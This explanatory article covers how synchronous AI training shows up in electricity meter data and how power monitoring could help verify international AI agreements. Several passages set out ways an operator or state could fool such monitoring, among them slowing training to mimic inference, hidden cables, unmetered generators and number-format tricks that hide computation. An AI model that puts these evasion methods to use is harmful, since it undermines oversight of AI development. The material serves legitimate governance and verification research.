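# Electrical load signatures of synchronous AI training compared with ordinary facility loads

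## What do electricity meters record, and why look there for AI training?

A site's electrical load is the power it draws from the grid, and its load signature is how that draw changes over time. An office's load follows the working day, and a factory's follows its shifts. When a data center trains a large AI model, its draw averaged over minutes stays high and nearly flat, often for weeks, but it rises and falls every second or few seconds with the steps of the calculation. Grid engineers study this pattern because fast swings on that scale can disturb the network. Researchers who work on international rules for AI are interested in it because a meter on the supply cable gives outsiders some evidence of what happens in a building that doesn't depend on the owner's word.

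### Power, energy and the facility meter

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured in watts or, for large sites, megawatts (MW), which are millions of watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 MW load that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could match. Sites have since grown much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the largest sites draw many times that much power.

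Utilities usually put the billing meter at or near a site's grid connection. This is called a facility meter because all the site's power passes through it. Most utilities bill by interval metering, which totals the energy used in fixed blocks of 15, 30 or 60 minutes. A 15-minute block of 25 MWh means an average of 100 MW, whether the load stayed at 100 MW or alternated evenly between 50 and 150 MW. Analysts often summarize many blocks with the load factor, which is the average power divided by the peak. A perfectly flat load has a load factor of 1.

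### From the grid connection to the chips

Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, traces the path of electricity through a large data center. Electricity arrives at high voltage at the point of interconnection, where the utility's network meets the site's. One or more main transformers lower the voltage, and smaller substations lower it again for distribution around the buildings. The current passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), cabinets of electronics and batteries that keep the servers running when the grid voltage sags. Distribution units carry it to the racks, and a power supply in each server converts it to the direct current the chips need. Cooling equipment draws from the same site supply.

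A meter can sit at several points along this route, and its position limits what anyone can conclude from the readings.

| Position | What the readings cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection (facility meter) | The whole site: chips, cooling, losses, any other tenants | Why the total changed |
| Main switchboard | One building or hall | What the site as a whole draws from the grid |
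| Rack or server | A group of chips with their processors and fans | The rest of the site, unless every rack has a meter |
| Counters inside the chips | Each chip's activity and power | Whether the operator has altered the readings |

Different events can produce the same reading on a facility's meter. If the reading falls by half, the servers may have stopped work, or they may be running as before on batteries and generators. Cheerla notes that the two cases can produce the same voltage and current at the grid connection, at least in a simple model of the load. Load can move to backup supply on a very large scale. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW in the territory of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, did so after a single fault on a transmission line.

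Metering closer to the chips removes some of that ambiguity but is harder to do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas a precise reading for every chip may require changes to the design of the servers, repeated thousands of times. However, whoever interprets a whole-site reading has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

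The path from chip to meter also smooths fast changes in power. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but according to Cheerla the server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so the site as a whole cannot ramp up or down in much less than about 50 milliseconds. Faster fluctuations mostly disappear inside the building. A swing that repeats once a second is slow enough to reach the meter unless batteries or other equipment absorb it.

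### What a meter can miss

Suppose a site's power swings smoothly between 70 and 100 MW once per second, a frequency of 1 hertz (Hz). A meter with a sampling rate of one instantaneous reading per second catches every swing at the same point. It therefore records a flat line at the level of the first reading, which could be 100 MW, 80 MW or any other value in that range.

If the meter instead takes a reading every 0.9 seconds, each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the swing than the one before. The readings then trace out one complete cycle every nine seconds, although the load has no nine-second cycle. This effect, in which a fast swing appears as a slower one, is called aliasing. The usual way to prevent it is to take more than two readings per cycle of the fastest swing present.

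Most meters do not take instantaneous readings anyway. They average over a window, and the length of the window matters as much as the sampling rate. One-second averages of the example all come to 85 MW, and the swing is gone. In general, if a meter averages over $\tau$ seconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency $f$ that survives is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

Averaging over a half-second window leaves about 64% of a 1 Hz swing. A 15-minute window leaves at most 0.035%, which would reduce a 30 MW swing to about 11 kW. Later analysis cannot recover the rest, so detection work starts from faster instruments. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) call for at least two readings a second and an averaging window of half a second or less.

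If a meter samples power often enough, an analyst can compute the record's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power swings at each frequency. A swing that repeats at a steady rate produces a narrow peak called a spectral line, while irregular fluctuations spread across many frequencies. A longer record separates neighboring frequencies more finely. The spacing in hertz is one divided by the record's length in seconds, so five minutes of data resolve steps of about 0.003 Hz. A modest swing can therefore stand out against much larger irregular ones if its rate holds steady.

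### Training, inference and synchronous training

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer runs example data through the model, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly, repeating this thousands or millions of times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the large training runs of the time as occupying hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. During either, operators occasionally save the model to storage, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

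Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. The chips first process the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generate the answer piece by piece. Serving software typically handles many requests together and adds or drops some at every step, so the mix of work keeps changing. The same chips can do both training and inference, though inference needs much less communication between them.

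In synchronous training, all the chips finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next. Large models need this coordination because their weights do not fit in the memory of one chip. Each step, called an iteration, has a computing phase followed by a communication phase, and the iteration frequency is the number of iterations per second. Because all the chips wait for the slowest one, a single overheating processor or congested network link can slow the entire run. The chips also work and pause together, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle.

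### Why look at power at all

Rules on AI training often apply only above a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above $10^{26}$. Both relied on figures supplied by developers. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking such figures.

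A government may be able to accept that when it regulates companies on its own soil. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), for example, suggests that cloud companies could use the technical data they already hold for billing to categorize their customers' work. Rival states have less reason to trust each other's data. Shavit describes the problem as one between a Prover, who develops the model, and a Verifier, who wants to know whether the Prover follows the rules and must assume that the Prover will cheat whenever it can do so unnoticed.

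Under Shavit's solution, which does not use power readings, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory, the developer would keep a transcript of the training run, and governments would track chips from the factory onward. The scheme's weak point is that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, so inspectors must also examine a sample of chips for tampering. A sensor outside the chips avoids part of this problem, and proposals began to include one in 2024.

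Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the suspected country's consent, either by placing devices to measure grid activity or by obtaining grid data through espionage. They argue that inspectors could reasonably estimate a data center's computation from its energy use, much as economists have questioned China's official growth figures by comparing them with electricity use. They concede that such coarse readings may catch only large violations, and that an evader could mask a data center's consumption or build the data center inside a power plant.

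In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider power draw as one of several external measurements that might distinguish training from inference at known sites. Measuring it doesn't require showing an inspector any code, which may be among a country's most sensitive secrets. But they think a state could fool many such measurements with little sacrifice, for instance by accepting training that runs 20% slower in order to look like inference. They therefore propose giving up some secrecy by having an inspector read the code once, record the power draw while the approved work runs, and afterwards check only that the draw stays close to that baseline. They are more confident that power draw, together with knowledge of any on-site generators, would confirm that a site had shut down if a treaty required it.

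Baker and colleagues would have inspectors use meters to estimate how much computing a site did, then check whether its declared jobs account for all of it. In one version, inspectors convert measured power into a number of operations, and in another they check whether the pattern of power over time fits the declared job. Meters cannot establish that the declarations are true, so trusted computers would have to re-run samples of the work. Baker and colleagues concede that a chip's useful output can range from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical peak, so no simple rule converts power into computation, and that hidden cables or unmetered generators could bypass the meter. They recommend off-chip sensors mainly where a modest amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

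Even so, five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities.

How much can the accounting version deliver? Baker returned to this with two co-authors in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They write a machine's power as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

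where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy that each operation costs, and $P_0$ is everything else, such as cooling and idle draw. A meter yields only $P$. The operator controls all three terms on the right, and $r$ varies widely with the precision of the numbers and the place in memory they come from. Many cheap operations can therefore draw exactly the same power as a few expensive ones. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the three calculate that in the worst case an operator could hide 1.16 times the computation that the machine could do in the whole period at its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.) That worst case pushes every uncertain quantity to the cheater's advantage at once, which a real machine may not allow, but even a schedule built to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41. Only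 with strong extra powers for the inspector, such as re-running the declared work under the observed operating conditions, does the limit fall to 0.059.

I think this is a serious problem for any plan to estimate the amount of computation from total energy use, including the conversion Wasil and colleagues hoped for. It matters less for detecting the type of work, because that depends on the timing of the power swings.

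### Three separate questions

People who discuss power data as evidence tend to treat three questions as one: whether a site is a large computing site, whether it runs AI chips, and whether those chips are training a model.

Electricity records are most useful for determining whether a site does large-scale computing, though the size of the load is not enough to settle it. As Koopmanschap and Barten observe, a utility can hardly overlook a 10 MW load on its network, but many industrial plants draw that much. Cooling equipment best distinguishes data centers from other buildings, and analysts find it in satellite images and building permits.

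It is harder to tell from outside whether the site runs AI chips. Many data centers hold only ordinary servers, and crypto miners often fill theirs with chips that can only mine. AI chips also run climate simulations, molecular dynamics and financial models. Ansari concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from such work.

Knowing whether the chips are training matters most under an agreement that restricts training but permits inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that inspectors would then have to tell the two apart on the same hardware. The main clue here is the rhythm of synchronous training, but it is indirect. Kimpson and colleagues, who tested their detector on simulated power data, stress that it responds to a periodic schedule, so another load with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

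Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A site full of AI chips may run only inference, and a strong one-second rhythm may come from a machine unrelated to AI. Even firm proof of training would not show whether the run broke any rule, since, as Shavit points out, a beneficial model and a harmful one can train on the same hardware and differ only in their code and data.

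## How does a synchronous training job make a site's power rise and fall?

A training site's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle because each chip alternates between arithmetic, which takes close to its maximum power, and exchanging results with other chips, which takes much less.

### What the chips do in one iteration

Each iteration starts with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its own small batch of training data through the model, or through the part of the model it holds. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the same layers to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers describing how each weight contributed to the error. Both passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. An H100 then draws close to its thermal design power of 700 watts, the most heat its cooling can remove continuously.

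Each chip now holds a gradient from different data, and the chips must combine these gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce before they can adjust the weights. The arithmetic units have little to do while the data travels, so power stays low until every chip has the combined gradient and can update its weights. Then the next iteration begins. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, that power falls because the calculations end, not because communication starts. A chip that finishes early therefore stays at low power until the slowest one finishes.

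Published figures for how far power falls differ widely. Choukse and colleagues write that a chip's power can drop close to its idle level. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured idle power of 72.5 watts for an H100. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives an 80% drop, which would take an H100 from 700 watts to 140. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses an average drop of only 30% in its grid simulations.

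One direct measurement shows a deep drop in power. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulation with another group's power readings, taken 50 times a second from a server with eight H100s training a small Llama model. The server mostly ran at about 82% of its rated power, but for 12% of the time it sat near 25%, a fall of roughly 70%. However, chips inside one server exchange gradients over much faster links than chips at opposite ends of a building, so this measurement doesn't settle what happens in a job with tens of thousands of chips.

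The length of the low phase varies too. Ko and Zhu put the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each iteration. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input through only a few of their parts, can spend more than half of the iteration communicating. They expect iterations in production to last one to ten seconds, a frequency of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Ko and Zhu simulate 0.5 to 1.5 Hz because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

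### A square wave and its harmonics

If power jumped between exactly two levels, a plot of it would be a square wave. Any repeating pattern is a sum of smooth waves, one at the rate of repetition (the fundamental) and others at whole-number multiples of it (the harmonics). Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, use this to work out the strength of each wave. If $\Delta P$ is the difference between the two levels and $D$ is the share of the iteration spent at the higher one, then the wave at $h$ times the iteration frequency has an amplitude of

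$$A_h = \frac{2\,\Delta P}{h\pi}\,\left|\sin(h\pi D)\right|$$

If a 2.5-second iteration consists of two seconds of computing and half a second of communication, $D$ is 0.8. The spectrum has lines at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 Hz, with amplitudes of about 37%, 30%, 20% and 9% of $\Delta P$. There is no line at 2 Hz because the sine is zero there. If the two phases had equal length, the fundamental would be 64% of $\Delta P$ and every even harmonic would vanish. The spacing of the lines gives the iteration frequency, and their relative heights roughly indicate how the job divides its time.

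Real lines are wider than this because the length of an iteration varies. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues assume that it holds steady over a run, but Kimpson and colleagues collect evidence that it doesn't. A slow chip or network link can cut a job's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes shift it by another 1% or 2%. Random variation between iterations widens the line without moving its center. With 10% variation and an iteration frequency of 1 Hz, the line becomes about 0.06 Hz wide, roughly twenty times the smallest frequency difference that a five-minute record can resolve. A lasting slowdown is worse for an observer because it moves the center of the line.

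Krajacic and colleagues note that power can also fluctuate faster, at 5 to 30 Hz, during the high phase. A likely cause is gradient accumulation, in which a chip splits its batch into smaller pieces and runs a forward and backward pass on each before the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues use eight pieces per iteration in their simulations. If the high phase lasts 0.7 seconds, the chip would process about eleven pieces a second, within that range.

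### Why lockstep matters so much

One H100 that swings by 560 watts is of no interest to a utility. Ten thousand of them might be, depending on their timing.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one chip's power, a measure of how far it typically is from its average. If the power of $N$ chips rises and falls together, the swings add, and the total has a standard deviation of $N\sigma$. If the chips vary independently, some draw more power while others draw less, and most of the movement cancels. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add instead, so the total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{N}\,\sigma$.

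Suppose 10,000 chips each spend 80% of an iteration at 700 watts and 20% at 140 watts. Each chip averages 588 watts with a standard deviation of 224 watts, and together they average 5.9 MW. The standard deviation of the total is 2.2 MW, or 38% of the average, if the chips run in lockstep, but 22 kW, or less than 0.4%, if their timing is independent.

Only some of the machines in a job may move in lockstep. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues model $K$ of a job's $N$ machines as moving together while the rest vary independently, which gives the total power a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K^2 + N - K}\,\sigma$. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips move together, the standard deviation is about 225 kilowatts, ten times what it would be if all of them varied independently. The researchers note that no public measurement gives the fraction that moves together across a large facility, so they leave it as a setting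 in the model.

Vercellino and colleagues tested the rule directly on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, each with four H100s, and measured the power every 0.1 seconds. The standard deviation of the power grew linearly with the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power rises and falls together. Going from 2 servers to 16 should then multiply it by eight, compared with about 2.8 if the servers vary independently. Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, also gave a linear result, although its power profile looked different. These figures cover whole sessions, including start-up, and the largest test had 64 chips, so they are good evidence for the rule but weak evidence about the size of the swing in a real cluster.

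The same arithmetic explains why inference power tends to look smoother. When a service runs many copies of a model for different users, the copies are not synchronized, so Kimpson and colleagues expect fluctuations in total power to grow only with the square root of the number of copies. This fits measurements from cloud data centers by Patel and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues. Training clusters left only about 3% of their power capacity unused at the peak, because their servers peaked together, while inference clusters left about 21% unused, even though their individual servers also had high peaks.

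### A trace from a production run

The best-known public record of the cycle, published by Choukse and colleagues, shows the power of chips in racks of DGX-H100 servers, Nvidia's eight-chip machines, during a large training job. In their data, power falls and recovers at intervals of a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. Most of the energy in the spectrum lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

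The companies normalized the trace to a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show power in megawatts. It was also measured at the chips, not at the site's meter. It is therefore useful for the timing of the swings but much less useful for their size at a grid connection.

Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues have since digitized the plot, which covers 152 seconds and shows synchronization pauses of about 0.65 seconds. They calculate that 70% of the variance in power lies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and 30% between 0.2 and 1 Hz. Six records of fine-tuning on a single server had less than 4% of their variance between 0.2 and 1 Hz, so the variation in this band seems to come from many servers waiting for each other. The researchers' simulation of a 2,840-server facility supports this explanation, with 46% of the second-by-second variance in the same band when the power of each job's servers rises and falls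 together, and 12% when it doesn't.

Jensen and colleagues found that the largest dips in the same trace come about 22 seconds apart. These dips produce a strong peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the band that Choukse and colleagues emphasize. An observer who looks only near 1 Hz could therefore miss a job's strongest power cycle. The published plot doesn't label the dips, so it is unclear whether the 22-second cycle is a full iteration with smaller cycles inside it or some other regular pause. The record also covers only about seven of these cycles.

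*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar square pattern in data from another operator. When eight servers trained the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the power of all eight dropped at the same moments. The operator took a reading only about every two seconds, which is too slow to follow a one-second cycle, so the plotted dips are either slower events or aliases of faster ones. When the model was ResNet, an older kind of image-recognition model, power stayed nearly flat through the main phase of training. The wave is therefore typical of large language models but does not appear in the training of every neural network.

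### From the chips to the meter

Jensen and colleagues give the example of a job with 50,000 chips that each draw 700 watts while computing, for a total of 35 MW. An 80% drop takes the load down to 7 MW, so it falls and rises by 28 MW in every iteration. Other published assumptions give quite different results for the same number of chips.

| Estimate | Swing per chip | Swing for 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
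| Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues: 700 watts to about 100, plus conversion losses | 667 W | 33 MW |
| Jensen and colleagues: 80% drop from 700 watts | 560 W | 28 MW |
| Newkirk and colleagues: 24 MW for 80,000 chips | 300 W | 15 MW |
| Ko and Zhu: 30% drop, applied here to a 700-watt chip | 210 W | 10.5 MW |

Newkirk and colleagues add that their 24 MW swing would happen within 20 milliseconds. Readings taken two seconds apart cannot confirm that timing, and the power supplies would slow the change before it reached the meter.

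The swing is a smaller share of the site's power than of the AI chips' power, because the processors, memory and fans in each server keep drawing power when the AI chips pause. Newkirk and colleagues report 8.4 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server under a stress test, of which the AI chips can account for 5.6. If the other 2.8 kilowatts never changed, the 6,250 servers in the example would fall from 52.5 MW to 24.5 MW. The swing would still be 28 MW, but it would be 53% of the peak instead of 80%. The steady part is probably smaller in an ordinary training run, because the stress test also loaded the processors fully.

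Cooling makes the swing a still smaller share of the site's power, because cooling equipment responds to heat that has built up over minutes. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues model air handling with a lag of about 60 seconds and chillers with a lag of about 120 seconds. A 60-second lag lets through less than 1% of a 0.4 Hz swing. Krajacic and colleagues put the servers' share of a data center's electricity at 60% to 90%, so the 28 MW swing would be between a third and a half of the whole site's peak. Conversion losses make the swing larger. If 10% of the power is lost between the grid and the chips, the grid has to supply 31 MW more in the computing phase than in the communication phase.

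Software can reduce the swing. Choukse and colleagues describe techniques that let a chip send data while it is still calculating, which shortens the low-power phase and keeps power higher during it. In the square-wave formula, cutting communication from 20% of the iteration to 10% nearly halves the fundamental, even if power drops just as far. Most large jobs still pause substantially to synchronize at the end of each iteration. Operators may also smooth the load with batteries or by giving idle chips extra work.

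As the previous section explained, the power supplies remove the fastest changes by keeping a site from ramping in much less than about 50 milliseconds. A steady 50-millisecond ramp has the same spectrum as a sudden step averaged over 50 milliseconds. This averaging preserves 99.9% of a 0.4 Hz swing and 90% of a 5 Hz ripple, but only about a fifth of a 30 Hz ripple. It also removes much of the overshoot that occurs when chips exceed their thermal design power for around 50 milliseconds at a time. Choukse and colleagues say that designers normally expect the racks' power supplies to absorb these peaks.

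### Checkpoints, starts, stops and failures

Some events interrupt the cycle for longer. The most regular is the checkpoint, with estimated lengths ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey write that load can fall almost to zero during a checkpoint, which "typically lasts a few milliseconds". Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues assume that a checkpoint occurs about every 20 minutes and lasts 30 to 180 seconds, at 40% of a busy server's usual power. *Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration* (2026) simulates checkpoints of the same length, but with power falling only to 75–85% of its average.

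None of these numbers comes from timing a checkpoint on a large run. The closest measurement is in *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), a laboratory study of a machine training GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. At a checkpoint, the current fell from near its peak to almost nothing within milliseconds, but the speed of that fall tells us little about how long the pause lasted. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show results from the same study just after their list, so their number may also describe the speed of the transition rather than the length of the pause.

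Both ends of the range are physically possible because a job saves a model in two stages. The chips copy their data into the servers' main memory, and the servers then write it to shared storage. Suppose a model has 175 billion weights, as GPT-3 does, and the job saves 12 bytes per weight, which covers the weight itself and two running averages used in training. The checkpoint is then 2.1 terabytes. If 10,000 chips share it evenly, each holds 210 megabytes and can copy that over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link in about four milliseconds. Writing the whole checkpoint to storage at 20 gigabytes per second takes 105 seconds. If the chips resume as soon as the copy finishes, a meter at the grid connection will show almost no change, but if they wait for the storage, the site's power drops for nearly two minutes. An observer therefore can't count on seeing checkpoints, and their absence is not evidence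 against training.

Power can fall much faster when a job stops than it rises when a job starts. In the Llama tests by Vercellino and colleagues, power took about three minutes to ramp up while the servers loaded the model and data and divided the work among themselves. When the GPT-2 run ended, the chip went from full load to near idle within a few mains cycles. Stopping a job on 50,000 H100s cuts the chips' draw from an average of about 29 MW to 3.6 MW at idle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that power stays low if the operator has no other job ready.

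One failed chip can halt all the others, so failures cause unplanned stops. Jensen and colleagues say that faults, restarts, stalled exchanges and checkpoints cause large drops in power every few minutes, often unpredictably. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that in clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, network problems in the all-reduce can leave chips idle for up to a few seconds. They also quote Meta, whose engineers saw power swings on the order of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100s and attributed them to checkpoints, waits for communication, and the startup and shutdown of the job. After a serious failure, the operator reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. With a checkpoint every 20 minutes, an average of ten minutes of work is lost, and the repeated work looks the same on a power meter as new training.

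Training jobs also stop at intervals to test the model. In the Stable Diffusion runs on 16 servers, Vercellino and colleagues saw power move between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. Most of that range came from pauses to generate test images, and little of it from the training iterations.

### Flat over hours, unsteady over seconds

A meter that averages over one minute shows the 50,000-chip example, whose iterations last 2.5 seconds, as a nearly flat load of 29.4 MW. The strongest spectral line has an amplitude of 10.5 MW, and a one-minute average retains at most 1.3% of it, or 0.14 MW. The load factor is therefore close to 1 when calculated from minute averages, but 0.84 when calculated from instantaneous readings, because the power peaks at 35 MW in every iteration.

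Checkpoints that last a minute or more still show up after this averaging, as do restarts and pauses for testing. A three-minute drop to 40% of normal power, the longest that Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues assume, would lower three consecutive one-minute readings from 29.4 MW to about 12 MW. Between such events, the job repeats the same iteration day and night, so the site's hourly demand hardly changes.

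This holds only if one long job fills most of the site. When many customers run shorter jobs, the number of busy servers rises during the working day and falls overnight. In the simulations by Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, that slow change in occupancy accounts for most of the facility's variation over minutes and hours, while servers running in lockstep within each job cause the swings over seconds.

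## How large are the swings measured at real sites?

Companies that train large models report power swings of tens of megawatts, but few have published the measurements behind that figure. Meta's engineers gave it in 2024 for the training of Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100s. It is only an order of magnitude, and it is high for a cluster of that size. The chips could draw about 17 MW at their thermal design power, or 25 MW with the rest of their servers. Even a complete stop would barely cause a swing of "tens" of megawatts, so the figure probably fits stops and restarts better than the dip in each iteration.

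Two Google engineers, Gan and Ranganathan (2025), write in *Balance of power* that they observed power fluctuations in the tens of megawatts on clusters devoted to machine learning, and they plot the power of one such cluster. The ramps were almost instantaneous, recurred as often as every few seconds and could go on for weeks or months. Gan and Ranganathan attribute the repeating swings mostly to the alternation of computing and communication within each step. They don't name the site or give the number of chips in the job, so readers can't convert the megawatts into a share of the load. Google also uses its own chips, called TPUs, and figures for an H100 may not apply to them.

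Oracle reports larger swings but gives less evidence for them. In an undated post, *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, its engineers write that swings on the company's cloud "can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts". The post plots power for individual chips, one of them running a synthetic workload, but not for a whole site.

Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports a still larger figure from Shannon Miller, the founder of Mainspring Energy, who claims that half the demand of a one-gigawatt data center, or 500 MW, can flicker on and off every few seconds. Miller's company works on local power systems for data centers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and Malik doesn't tie the claim to a particular site. Malik also reports that batteries, generators and cooling equipment at AI sites are malfunctioning or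 wearing out far sooner than their owners expected, which is indirect evidence that the swings are real and large.

Grid engineers use a similar range. In *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) write that training can swing a site's load by tens of megawatts to over 100 MW, and that bigger clusters and heavier workloads cause larger swings. They take the range from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid.

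### The swings on Dominion Energy's network

The most detailed public record comes from Dominion Energy, a utility whose territory includes Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes an episode in that territory in July 2025.

A data center rated at 100 MW connects to Dominion's network at a 230-kilovolt substation. The area has no power plant of its own and normally receives power over two routes. When a line on one route went out of service, all of the area's power had to flow through the other, which was a single line. Operators then saw the flow on that line rise and fall by 10 to 15 MW, and an alarm for loading above 90% of the line's thermal limit went off intermittently.

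The alarm switched on and off because the control room's readings were too infrequent to follow the swing, which took 2.5 seconds per cycle. Control-room systems typically update every one to five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Each reading therefore measured the line at an arbitrary point in the cycle, and only some readings were above the threshold.

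The operators suspected instability with good reason, because losing a line weakens the local network, and in a weak network the controllers in power equipment can start to work against each other and oscillate. Dominion had seen this before. Such an instability can grow until protective equipment disconnects something, so operators have to treat it as urgent. A load that repeats its own cycle is much less alarming because the cycle doesn't depend on the state of the grid.

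### How the engineers found the source

Recorders at four substations sampled voltage and current 4,800 times a second and used the samples to calculate synchrophasors 60 times a second. Synchrophasors are time-stamped estimates of the size and timing of the mains wave, and are the output of a grid sensor called a phasor measurement unit (PMU). Most of the analysis used 30 readings a second.

After the outage, the spectrum of the C–D line had new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its harmonics. Over a ten-minute window, the swing was almost entirely in active power, the part that does work. Oscillations on Dominion's network often involve voltage and reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing work.

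The team then compared how much each line and load contributed to the swing at 0.40, 0.80 and 1.20 Hz. Load 2, one of the data center's two supplies, played a large part, with notable contributions at the two higher frequencies. Load 1 contributed nothing, although the two normally carry equal shares of the site's demand. Older records showed that this was because the site had temporarily moved demand from Load 1 to Load 2 that July.

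The same power passes through every link of a single path, so the line feeding the area swung just as strongly as Load 2, and the size of the swing alone could not show that Load 2 was the source. The researchers therefore calculated the cross-spectrum of power and voltage, which measures how strongly the two vary together at each frequency and with what delay. A load that draws more power lowers the voltage around it, so if Load 2 was driving the swing, the voltage should respond to its power in a predictable way. At both 0.40 and 0.80 Hz, the result for Load 2 matched what they expected of a source.

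The site had been cycling earlier in the day, before the outage at about 18:05. When the team plotted the whole day, weaker versions of the spectral lines seen on the C–D line after the outage were already there before it, and Load 2's own spectrum didn't change at 18:05. The outage looked like the trigger because the C–D line's spectrum changed sharply at that moment. The site happened to go quiet shortly before the outage, so comparing only the minutes before and after would have shown a calm line starting to swing.

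The outage actually sent the site's whole swing down one line. Mishra and colleagues add that a standard detector, which responds to the total energy of the fluctuations, would probably have led to the same mistake the operators made.

The swing also faded quickly with distance. At substation D it split among two large transformers and three other lines, so each carried only a small fraction of it. The nearest power plant, which has four gas turbines and a capacity of 700 MW, had no noticeable response. An outside observer would have needed a sensor on the lines that feed the site to see its cycle.

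### A year of changing rhythms

Dominion had sensor data for Load 2 going back to its commissioning in June 2024, so the team could check whether the July episode was typical. A year of readings at 30 per second is nearly a billion values per signal, which the team considered too many to process, so they used averaged, lower-resolution data and analyzed current instead of power. This is adequate for swings slower than 1 Hz.

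The frequency of the site's power swings changed over time, with each pattern lasting at least several days. From mid-June to early September 2024, power cycled at 0.7 Hz, or once every 1.4 seconds, on top of slower variations, a pattern that never returned. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after nearly a year of operation. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, or once every five seconds. The 0.2 Hz peaks drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025, and the researchers aren't sure that the same process caused both.

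These patterns are what one would expect from a training site. The frequencies fall within the 0.1 to 1 Hz range that researchers expect of production iterations, and a load that jumps between two levels would produce harmonics. A new model or a different number of chips would change the length of an iteration and therefore the frequency. Drifting peaks could come from a job whose iterations speed up and slow down.

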